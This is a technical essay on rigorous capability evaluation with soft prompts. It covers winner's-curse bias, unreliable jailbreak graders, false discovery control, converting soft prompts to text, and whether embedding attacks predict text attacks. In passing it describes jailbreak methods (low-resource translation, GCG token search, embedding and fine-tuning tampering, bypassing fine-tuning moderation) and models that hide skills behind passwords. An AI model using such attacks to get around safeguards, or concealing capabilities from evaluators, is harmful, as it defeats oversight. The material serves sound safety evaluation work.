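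Better instructions alone can produce gains that an evaluator might credit to a soft prompt. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts to make small models rate chatbot replies as people do. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With a short instruction, Qwen 3.5 9B scored −0.40 on toxicity. With the longer guideline given to the human raters, it scored 0.76 without any training. Comparing a soft prompt with only the short instruction would have made the soft prompt look far more necessary than it was.

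There is no exact way to convert gradient steps into attempts at writing a text prompt. A workable rule is to give both methods the same labelled examples, compare the same number of candidates from each on the same items, and record the computing time. Janusko and colleagues also inserted untrained vectors, a useful extra baseline that shows whether the mere presence of unfamiliar vectors changes the score. Too little tuning can also put the soft prompt at a disadvantage, as in TamperBench, which tuned every attack except the one on embeddings.

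### Choosing the best of many settings

Suppose an evaluator tries 40 settings, each a combination of prompt length, step size and starting point, and scores the resulting soft prompts on the same 100 items. All 40 have a true accuracy of 50%. Their scores will still differ, because 100 items are a small sample. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. Any one prompt has only a 1.76% chance of scoring 61% or more. With 40 prompts, the chance that at least one does so is $1-(1-0.0176)^{40}$, or about 51%. The highest of 40 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.16 standard errors above the mean, so the expected score of the best prompt is

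$$0.50+2.16\times 0.05\approx 0.61$$

The evaluator would report 61% for a prompt that gets half of all questions right.

This calculation assumes independent errors, but the same model answers the same items with every prompt, so the prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the excess falls from 11 points to about 5. Using 400 items instead of 100 also halves the excess.

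The pipeline's three separate sets of items remove the excess, provided that the evaluator scores only the winning prompt on the last set. Good luck on the items used to choose the prompt does not carry over to new ones, so the expected final score in the example is 50%. If she changes a setting after seeing the final score and tries again, she is using the last set to choose, and she needs new items for the final score.

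Janusko and colleagues depart slightly from this rule. For each model, their headline result comes from whichever of two starting points did better on the test data. With only two options and 1,941 test items, the resulting overestimate is probably tiny compared with the gains they report. An evaluator who did the same with 40 settings and 100 items would have the problem described above.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this excess, known as the winner's curse, after real searches for text prompts. They used random search and DSPy, a tool that optimises prompts automatically, on eleven open-weight models with mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. Each search could use between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens and ended with a shortlist of candidates. The researchers scored the shortlist on questions the search had not used.

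Their method, SIREN, randomly splits those questions ten times. In each split, the scores on one half give candidate $k$, with score $s_k$, the weight

$$q_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{\ell}e^{s_\ell}}$$

and the other half provides the scores that these weights combine. SIREN averages the ten results and computes an interval that allows for chance in both the choosing and the scoring. The table gives each method's average error, in percentage points, relative to a reference value that Zhang and colleagues computed from 100,000 random splits:

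| Subject and search | Best score on all questions | Best on one half, scored on the other, ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The errors were large enough to change decisions about whether the tuned system was better than the default one. Reporting the best score led to the same decision as the reference in 109 of the 176 combinations of model, subject, search and budget, and SIREN did so in 167.

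These results favor SIREN because the reference uses SIREN's own weights. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the formula makes the weights nearly equal. For example, two candidates with accuracies of 60% and 50% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and the best candidate may really be better than that average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods' errors partly reflect this difference.

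Subtracting the second column of errors from the first cancels the reference and leaves a difference of 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four rows. This is a better estimate of how much choosing and scoring on the same questions added to the score. It is still slightly too high, because choosing on half the questions will sometimes pick a worse prompt. An evaluator who wants to know how well her best soft prompt works should also prefer the simple split, since SIREN would report roughly the average of all her candidates.

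Sometimes experts can supply only a hundred or so questions, too few for three useful sets. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much a top score is inflated by selection without using extra data. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, find the top model in each sample, and measure how far its score on the sample exceeds its score on the whole benchmark. They then scale down the average gap to account for the full benchmark's larger size. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimated that the two leading entries' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The estimates for 14 benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

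To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. An evaluator could apply the same correction to 40 soft prompts, but it would not remove the advantage the prompts gain from being scored on questions used to train them.

### What graders get wrong

The simplest graders match keywords, and a common one in jailbreak research counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Using this rule, Nguyen and colleagues found that translating harmful requests into rarely used languages worked 96% of the time. When a language model graded the replies using written scoring instructions, the rate was 2.7%. Of the 50 Vicuna replies they examined, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

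They also ran each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times on Llama 2. The keyword rule counted at least one success for every request, the model grader for half of them, and an informal reading by one of the researchers for about 42%. Some of the replies that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. Such output is a particular risk with soft prompts, which can push a model far from ordinary text. Checking answers by keyword has a similar weakness, since a reply that listed every Harry Potter character would be marked correct on a question about the name of Harry's godfather.

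Model graders can also miss fluent answers that are wrong. The scoring instructions in that study ask the grader to rate how specific and how convincing a reply is, and neither rating requires the reply to be true, so a detailed recipe that would not work could get full marks. Graders also differ in how well they notice mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues asked three small models to rate 500 answers out of 10, before and after errors were inserted into the reasoning. Qwen3-8B lowered its average rating from 8.33 to 3.80, but Llama 2 lowered its average only from 7.88 to 6.76.

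*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human labels on two sets of replies. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, did best, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% and 95.2% of replies. Of the replies that people had marked as failures, it marked 5.8% and 3.9% as successes. The team that developed JADES also built the first dataset, so the result on the second is stronger evidence.

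When successes are rare, a grader can agree with most human labels and still be wrong about many of the replies it passes. The JailbreakBench grader agreed with 85.5% of the labels in the second set, but people had judged 35% of the replies it passed to be failures. Only 73 of the 330 replies in that set were labeled successes, so a program that rejected every reply would have agreed with 78% of the labels.

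Even a small grading error rate becomes serious when a task counts as solved if any of 100 replies passes. If a grader wrongly passes 3.9% of failed replies and its errors are independent, a model that never succeeds will appear to succeed on 98% of tasks. Real errors tend to cluster on particular tasks, which would lower the figure. An evaluator who uses this rule should still have a person check the reply behind each pass.

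Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the bias in a single-try score. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the grader passes and $f$ the share of failures that it passes. The expected score $m$, and the true rate recovered from it, are

$$m=t\,a+f\,(1-a),\qquad a=\frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, a measured rate of 8% corresponds to a true rate of 3.5%. In one of their examples, two systems both succeed half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each system. Soft-prompt outputs may contain more strange text than text-prompt outputs, so the evaluator should estimate $t$ and $f$ separately for each.

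These estimates require human labels. If she has people label 200 failed outputs and the grader passes 5% of them, the standard error of $f$ is about 1.5 percentage points. Labels can also expose faults that persist however many times the grading is repeated. Janusko and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, with the short toxicity instruction, had partly reversed the rating scale. Reversing its answers raised agreement from −0.54 to 0.39.

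In blind grading, the evaluator mixes the outputs from text and soft prompts in random order and removes anything that identifies their source, so that knowing the source can't bias human or model graders. An odd style may still reveal that an output came from a soft prompt. The evaluator should also avoid computing the final score with the grader that supplied rewards during the search, because the search may have found prompts that exploit that grader's mistakes.

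It is safest to choose tasks that a program can grade. A program can still mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, so the evaluator should read a sample of both passes and failures before the full run.

### Many behaviours at once

A suite that tests many behaviours will produce false alarms even with a perfect grader. For each behaviour, the evaluator can compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the soft prompt were no better than the text baseline. A result usually counts as a finding if its p-value is below 0.05. If a suite tests 60 behaviours and the soft prompt has no real advantage on any of them, this threshold will produce three false findings on average, and the chance of at least one is 95% if the tests are independent. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calculates the same average for 60 tests in its own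 setting.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the 60 p-values must be below 0.00083. This limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, but it also rejects many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all those reported. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and, in the form that *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses, adjusts the $i$-th to

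$$q_{(i)}=\min_{j\ge i}\frac{p_{(j)}\,M}{j}$$

Suppose the five smallest of the 60 p-values are 0.0002, 0.001, 0.0018, 0.003 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05. Without correction, the evaluator would report five behaviours. With Bonferroni, she would report only the first. With Benjamini–Hochberg, she would report four, because the fourth has an adjusted value of 0.045 and the fifth 0.144. She should compute each p-value from the final items and only for the prompt she has already chosen. If she tests 20 soft prompts for each behaviour on those items, she runs 1,200 tests.

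The problem is worse when a language model both proposes the behaviours and decides which are real. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on five tasks, including finding when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. The estimated false discovery rates ranged from 0.4 to 1.

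Their correction uses e-values, a measure of evidence that grows as the p-value shrinks. For a constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, they set

$$E=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}$$

An evaluator who reports $k$ findings from up to $K$ tests at a false discovery rate of $\alpha$ needs an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha k)$ for each finding. A single finding among 60 behaviours needs an e-value of 1,200 at a rate of 5%. With $\kappa=0.5$, a p-value of 0.0002 converts to an e-value of only about 35. But the evaluator can multiply e-values from successive batches of new data, and a second result of the same strength raises the product to 1,250. The limit on the false discovery rate also holds when the behaviours are related, as they often are in a red-teaming suite.

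In the experiments by Madras and colleagues, this correction lowered the false discovery rate to about the 10% target, but the methods also found 36% fewer real patterns on average. A newer procedure, DISCO, recovered some of that loss by adapting to the number of behaviours actually tested.

Missing a dangerous capability may do more harm than a false alarm, so a strict threshold is a poor way to decide what to investigate. Evaluators can instead screen behaviours at the usual 5% significance level and then test every positive on new items. If none of 60 behaviours is real, about three will pass the screening, and an average of 0.15 will also pass a second test at 5%. The second test requires no new search because evaluators can reuse the vectors they have already found.

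### What to report about one finding

The table shows what a report on the route-planning test could contain. All the figures are hypothetical.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Pass rule and threshold | A program follows the route to the goal; the model must solve 80% of grids; both rules fixed before the search |
| Items | 500 for training, 200 for choosing settings, 200 for the final score, used once |
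| Prompt length | 16 vectors, chosen from 1, 4, 16 and 64 |
| Seeds | Five random starting points at each length; with 16 vectors, scores on the choosing items ranged from 52% to 88% |
| Budget | 20 searches of 2,000 steps and 40 hours on one graphics card; the same hours for text prompts |
| Text baseline | Best of 20 text prompts, one try per grid: 41% |
| Held-out score | One try per grid: 84%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 88% |
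| Gain over text | 43 points, with a 95% interval from 35 to 51 |
| Failed runs | 8 of 20 searches fell short on the choosing items and 3 were still improving when they stopped |
| Grader check | A person read 50 passes and 50 failures and found no errors |
| Other tests | One of 60 behaviours in the suite; adjusted p-value below 0.001 |

The interval for the gain comes from comparing the two prompts on each grid. In this example, the model solves 92 grids with the soft prompt but not with the text prompt, and the reverse is true for 6. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes these paired comparisons, and also the larger standard errors needed when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage.

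These intervals account only for variation from the choice of grids. They do not show whether a new search would find an equally good prompt, so the report also needs the range of results across starting points and the number of failed runs. Leaving out the 11 failed or unfinished searches would make the skill look much easier to find than it was.

The score of 84% is above the threshold, but the interval extends down to 78%, so the evaluator cannot yet be confident that the model solves at least 80% of such grids. To settle this, she can choose a larger sample size in advance and score the same vectors on that many new grids.

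## From a found soft prompt to ordinary text

A successful soft prompt shows what a model can do when an evaluator sets its input vectors freely. In the hypothetical route-planning report, the model solved 84% of grids with the soft prompt and 41% with the best text prompt. If people can only type to the model, the evaluator needs to know whether some text she didn't try would work as well as the vectors. She would also like to interpret the vectors, because a readable version would give her a text to test.

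A text version would also help show that the search did not teach the model the skill. Twenty soft-prompt vectors, each with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, hold 1.3 million bits. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 20-token text holds at most about 340 bits, too few for a 2,000-bit answer key. If such a text brings out the same skill on held-out items, the answers must come largely from the model.

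Che and colleagues point out that there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so the evaluator cannot try every text. The evaluator therefore needs a way to turn the vectors into words.

### Why the nearest tokens mislead

The simplest way is to replace each vector $p_i$ with the token $v$ whose embedding $e_v$ has the largest dot product with it:

$$v_i=\arg\max_v\; e_v^\top p_i$$

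Replacing a soft-prompt vector with its nearest token loses most of the information in the vector. For example, doubling the vector's length leaves the nearest token unchanged but can change what the model does.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading the result can be. They searched for soft prompts that solve one task while their nearest tokens spell out an unrelated text $t$. To do so, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

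$$\mathcal{L}'(P)=\mathcal{L}(P)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert P-E(t)\rVert^2}{n}$$

Here $E(t)$ is the text's embeddings, $n$ is the number of vectors and $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets how strongly the penalty pulls the soft prompt towards the text. They used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and 62 texts. About half were instructions for other tasks and the rest were random sentences. The last column of the table gives the word overlap between the nearest tokens and the chosen text, where 100 is a perfect match:

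| Task | Accuracy without the penalty (%) | Accuracy with the penalty (%) | Overlap with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

A soft prompt that classifies film reviews can look like the instructions for writing a question and lose almost no accuracy. Khashabi and colleagues call this effect "prompt waywardness". It was stronger for longer prompts and larger models, and weaker for very short prompts. With four vectors, the overlap stayed below 60%.

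The experiment shows that misleading soft prompts exist close to almost any text, but not that an ordinary search usually ends at one. Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for them, starting from the embeddings of the unrelated text. Still, an evaluator who has only the nearest tokens can't tell whether they are misleading. She should be especially careful if her search started from a written instruction, because the nearest tokens may still spell out that instruction even when a small shift in the vectors causes the whole effect. She can check for this by typing the instruction and scoring the result.

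A search that starts elsewhere may produce a soft prompt that can't be read as text. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a researcher's self-published post, describes a soft prompt that made Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answer concisely. The tokens nearest to its vectors were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean. The cosine similarity between the vectors and these tokens was about 0.09, an angle of about 85 degrees, so the vectors were nearly perpendicular to even the nearest tokens.

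Bailey and colleagues reported a similar pattern in a 2023 workshop paper, *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*. According to *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026), Bailey's group found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. This makes a soft prompt weaker evidence of what users can do, because the vectors may have an effect that no text reproduces. But a text far from the soft prompt may still produce the same behaviour, because two very different inputs can lead to similar activations in later layers.

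### Translating the vectors into words

Since the vectors carry information the model can use, one can try to have the model describe them. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva proposed InSPEcT, a method for doing this, in 2024. According to Kongsomjit and colleagues, it takes the activations that a soft prompt produces at one layer and inserts them at another layer while the model processes text asking for a description. The model then continues that text, ideally by describing the task.

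The result depends heavily on the choice of the two layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 combinations, and most of them produced nonsense. With the best combination, the description for classifying film reviews into two grades mentioned positive and negative sentiment. For deciding what type of answer a question needs, the output was "The final answer is", followed by the number 6.

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a separate translator instead. They fine-tuned the same Llama model with LoRA to take the 20 vectors of a soft prompt as input and write a description of its task. The training data were pairs of soft prompts and descriptions, so they first had to train a soft prompt for every task. Their general translator used 539 tasks, such as summarising text and judging whether an explanation is plausible, with ten paraphrases of each description. They kept another 96 tasks for testing.

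They then used the translator's descriptions as ordinary prompts and measured performance with ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of the model's output with a reference answer. The soft prompts scored about 0.70 and the descriptions 0.22. On average, the descriptions kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions.

Most of the loss seems to come from using a plain description of the task instead of a soft prompt, and only a small part from translation. The original human-written task descriptions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks, and the translator came close to them on the test tasks. Some of the loss is probably due to format, since a correct but wordy reply shares few words with a short reference answer. A longer text with worked examples might close much of the gap, so these results don't show that text can reach only a third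 of what soft prompts bring out.

The descriptions also varied widely in performance. About a quarter of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as the original ones, but 16% did worse than a generic prompt with no information about the task. The 0.22 score came from choosing the best of ten descriptions for each soft prompt, based on its training items. Using a single description gave a score of 0.18.

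A fluent description can still be wrong. When the general translator was given a soft prompt for rating film reviews on a five-grade scale, it wrote clear instructions for labelling sentences as invitations, retweets or information. An evaluator should therefore treat each description as a hypothesis and test it as a prompt on held-out items. A description that works has a practical advantage over a vector because text can be used on other models. The translator's descriptions did no worse on GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model, than on the Llama model.

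### What a translator may miss

A translator learns which descriptions usually go with which vectors. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions in its training data specify what a task is but not how a model should solve it. This may be enough for ordinary tasks, but it is a serious limitation when a capability is hidden.

Suppose a model writes good programs only after a password, and a search finds a soft prompt that has the same effect. The translator has learned to describe tasks, so its most likely output is something like "Write a program that solves the problem". The description would be accurate, but typing it would not unlock the skill. The evaluator might then conclude that no text prompt can unlock the skill, even though the password does.

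The same problem arises if the capability lies outside the translator's training tasks. The translator may turn a prompt that brings out an unusual chemistry skill into a familiar instruction for answering science questions. The evaluator could not detect this error from the translator's fluency or its average score on ordinary tasks.

An evaluator could add unusual cases to the training data by locking harmless skills in many copies of the target model, each with a different password. The translator would then be trained to name the password from a soft prompt that opens the lock. This is untested and might fail because a soft prompt that opens a lock need not resemble the password. For ordinary tasks, Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest training on tasks built from smaller ones so that the translator learns to describe a procedure. Their whole process took about three days on an A100, and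 a different target model would need a new translator.

### Soft prompts trained inside a sentence

The post on contextualised soft prompts tries to make the vectors easier to describe from the start. It trains four vectors to make Gemma 3 4B's output probabilities match those the model produces when given a text instruction, such as "Be concise". Placing the vectors in front of the user's message removed 97% of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ.

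The model could not describe these vectors well. When asked what they meant, it gave answers such as "Rewrite" and a muddled reference to summarising an instruction. With vectors trained to produce Spanish replies, it answered in Spanish, so the vectors were still controlling the style of the description.

The author then trained the vectors inside short sentences with a gap, such as "Be ___", "Act ___" and "You should ___". The new vectors closed 99% of the divergence for concise replies, and the model described them as "Be concise". It described the new Spanish vectors as an instruction to speak in Spanish. Training in several sentence frames apparently favored vectors that work like a missing word or phrase.

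The evidence from inside the model is less clear. The author used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The text instruction for conciseness activated 532 features at one middle layer. The ordinary soft prompt activated 5 of these and the contextualised one activated 36, which is a large improvement but still only about 7% of the total.

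A third experiment comes closer to the evaluator's problem because the target behaviour had no known text version. The author added a vector to the model's activations to give it a dramatic literary style, then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. Here the sentence frames made the imitation less close. The contextualised prompt closed 66% of the divergence, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. The model's descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which is at least a usable hypothesis, but also the names of nonexistent characters.

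These are preliminary results from one small model, and all three targets concerned style or language. A skill such as writing exploits for software flaws may not fit into a phrase after "Be". The descriptions also come from the target model, so if its training has led it to conceal a skill, its descriptions of the vectors may be misleading too. The easiest way for an evaluator to use the idea is to run a few contextualised searches alongside the ordinary ones and test every description they produce.

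### Searching for text with the soft prompt as a guide

An evaluator can also skip the description and search for text that has the same effect as the vectors. Let $P^*$ be the soft prompt she found. She can look for the text $t$ that makes the model's output probabilities as close as possible to those with $P^*$:

$$\min_t\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid P^*,x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid t,x)\big)\Big]$$

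The average runs over task items $x$. This reverses the training in the post, which trained the vectors to imitate text. It gives the text search a detailed target even for tasks without reference answers. However, the search again has to choose among tokens, and part of it may go toward copying quirks of the soft prompt that are unrelated to the skill.

Gradients still help choose tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for example, uses the gradient to propose replacements for tokens in a prompt, then runs the model to find which replacement works best. In experiments by Che and colleagues, one such search took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes and up to 50 backward passes, while their embedding attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes. Text search is therefore likely to use more compute than embedding search when following up a finding.

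Searches of this kind often produce strings that no person would write. *ContextBench* (2025, published at ICLR 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether methods can find inputs that are both effective and fluent. One task asks for fluent text that strongly activates a chosen sparse-autoencoder feature in a Gemma or Llama model. The task's 205 features vary in ways that may affect difficulty, such as how often they occur and whether a single word or a whole paragraph activates them. Other tasks represent uses in safety work.

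*ContextBench* scores elicitation strength (how far a method brings out the feature or behaviour) separately from fluency. Existing methods struggled to do well on both. The paper introduces two improved versions of Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation, which edits tokens with the help of gradients. One version uses a language model to assist the search, and the other uses a diffusion model, which can fill in missing parts of a text. Both achieved a strong balance between elicitation strength and fluency.

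The feature task suggests another route from vectors to text. An evaluator could identify which features her soft prompt activates and then search for fluent text that activates the same ones. Nobody seems to have tested this on a hidden capability. The post's results suggest it may fail for ordinary soft prompts, because the few features those prompts shared with the text instruction mostly detected anomalies and noise.

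A capability should count as reachable even if the text that elicits it is not fluent, because a user can paste a meaningless string into a chat window as easily as a sentence. Fluency still matters for judging risk, since an ordinary user is unlikely to come up with such a string and a filter for strange inputs may catch it. The evaluator should therefore report success rate and fluency separately.

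### Whether success with vectors predicts success with text

If no text works, the evaluator may still want to estimate the chance that an untried text would. Che and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They had 65 versions of their unlearned biology models, most of them checkpoints saved at different stages, and checked whether the versions most vulnerable to one attack were also the most vulnerable to others.

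Their embedding attack was more restricted than a free soft prompt. It shifted the embeddings of a fixed sentence that introduced the biology questions, and it limited the size of the shift to keep the vectors near those of real text. An unrestricted search could be more powerful but might predict text attacks less well.

The correlations in the table come from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper. They are second-hand, so the exact values need caution, but they agree with the pattern that Che and colleagues describe. The correlation is with the most successful text attack on each version, and the last column compares average gains:

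| Attack | Correlation with best text attack | Text attacks it outperformed | Strength relative to text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing input embeddings | 0.58 | 54% | 0.99 |
| Changing activations | 0.66 | 72% | 2.94 |
| Pruning (removing some weights) | 0.87 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | 0.84 | 51% | 1.72 |
| Best fine-tuning on biology | −0.16 | 98% | 8.12 |

Pruning recovers little knowledge, but it predicts the success of text attacks well because it recovers the most from the versions they also break. Fine-tuning on biology recovers a great deal from almost every version, so it is a poor predictor of which ones are vulnerable to text attacks. The embedding attack is about as strong as the text attacks but predicts their success only moderately. Its correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation between versions, compared with three-quarters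 for pruning. Text attacks predict one another better than the embedding attack does, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97.

The embedding attack can still help predict how well text attacks will work. Che and colleagues tried to predict the success of the best text attack on each model version, using every possible set of three other attacks. The set with the smallest average error combined the embedding attack with two text attacks. When they used sets of four, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.83 if at least one attack changed weights or activations, and 0.77 if none did.

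In a tougher test, Che and colleagues used a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had not seen. Correlations were weaker, and only pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text remained clearly predictive. In a smaller experiment, they used eight models trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. They found no reliable correlation, though nine models are too few to rule one out. All the models in both experiments were variants of the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

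These correlations are also hard to apply to a single finding because they compare models. They show that a model more vulnerable to one attack tends to be more vulnerable to another, but they don't give the probability that some text will also bring out a skill found with a particular soft prompt. To estimate that, researchers would need to collect many skills that soft prompts bring out, then run an equally thorough text search for each.

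Fine-tuning gives a more cautious estimate. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of five text attacks on 64 of the 65 versions, and matched or beat the private attack on 60. In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025), a co-author of the paper, argues that evaluators should therefore fine-tune even closed models to get a conservative estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve. He also claims that fine-tuning is at least as good as any other method when a capability is hidden behind an unknown trigger. Niyigaba and colleagues later found an exception. On their password-locked models, worked examples in the prompt did much better than full fine-tuning. So when fine-tuning on a few examples fails, a text prompt may still succeed.

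### Labels for a suite's findings

A suite can record the outcome for each capability with one of three proposed labels. They are meant for cases where the evaluator has set the threshold in advance and scored every prompt on held-out items.

| Label | Evidence | Meaning for an open-weight model | Meaning for a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by text | At least one text prompt passes | Anyone who runs the model can use the capability | Users may be able to use it, unless other safeguards stop them |
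| Reached only by soft prompt | A soft prompt passes, the controls for teaching support the result, and no text prompt passes within a stated budget | Anyone with the weights and some technical skill can use it | Users cannot insert the vectors, but an untried text may work |
| Not reached | No text prompt or soft prompt passes | The capability may still appear after fine-tuning | The search may have missed it, and so may the text prompts |

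For an open-weight model, the first two labels differ mainly in effort. Once someone has found the vectors, others can copy them. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights should therefore treat a dangerous capability under either label as available. If neither kind of prompt elicits the capability, the developer still needs to test whether fine-tuning does.

The second label matters most for a closed model. It shows that earlier tests with text prompts underestimated the model, though not that the public can use the capability. The evaluator should then run a larger text search that uses translated descriptions, worked examples and token editing, as well as the agents that write red-teaming prompts. If the capability is serious enough, the developer may want extra safeguards before that search ends. Anyone who stole the weights could also use the vectors.

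Some closed models come with a fine-tuning service, which lets customers change a copy of the model without seeing its weights. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, includes attacks that try to get past these services' moderation. A finding of "not reached" for one of these models requires the same fine-tuning test as for an open-weight model, within the service's limits.

In the route-planning example, the finding starts as "reached only by soft prompt" because the best text prompt solved 41% of grids, below the 80% threshold. Suppose a translated description raises this to 58%, and a token-editing search then finds a string of unrelated words that solves 86% of a fresh set of grids. The label changes to "reached by text", and the evaluator notes in the report that the string is not fluent. If the string had solved only 70%, the label would have stayed the same, but the evaluator would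 have reported the smaller gap.

The accuracy of the word "only" in the second label depends on the text search, so the report should give the number of text prompts tried, the search methods, the computing time and the date. If the developer keeps the vectors, evaluators can use them as a target for newer text-search methods while the model remains in service.
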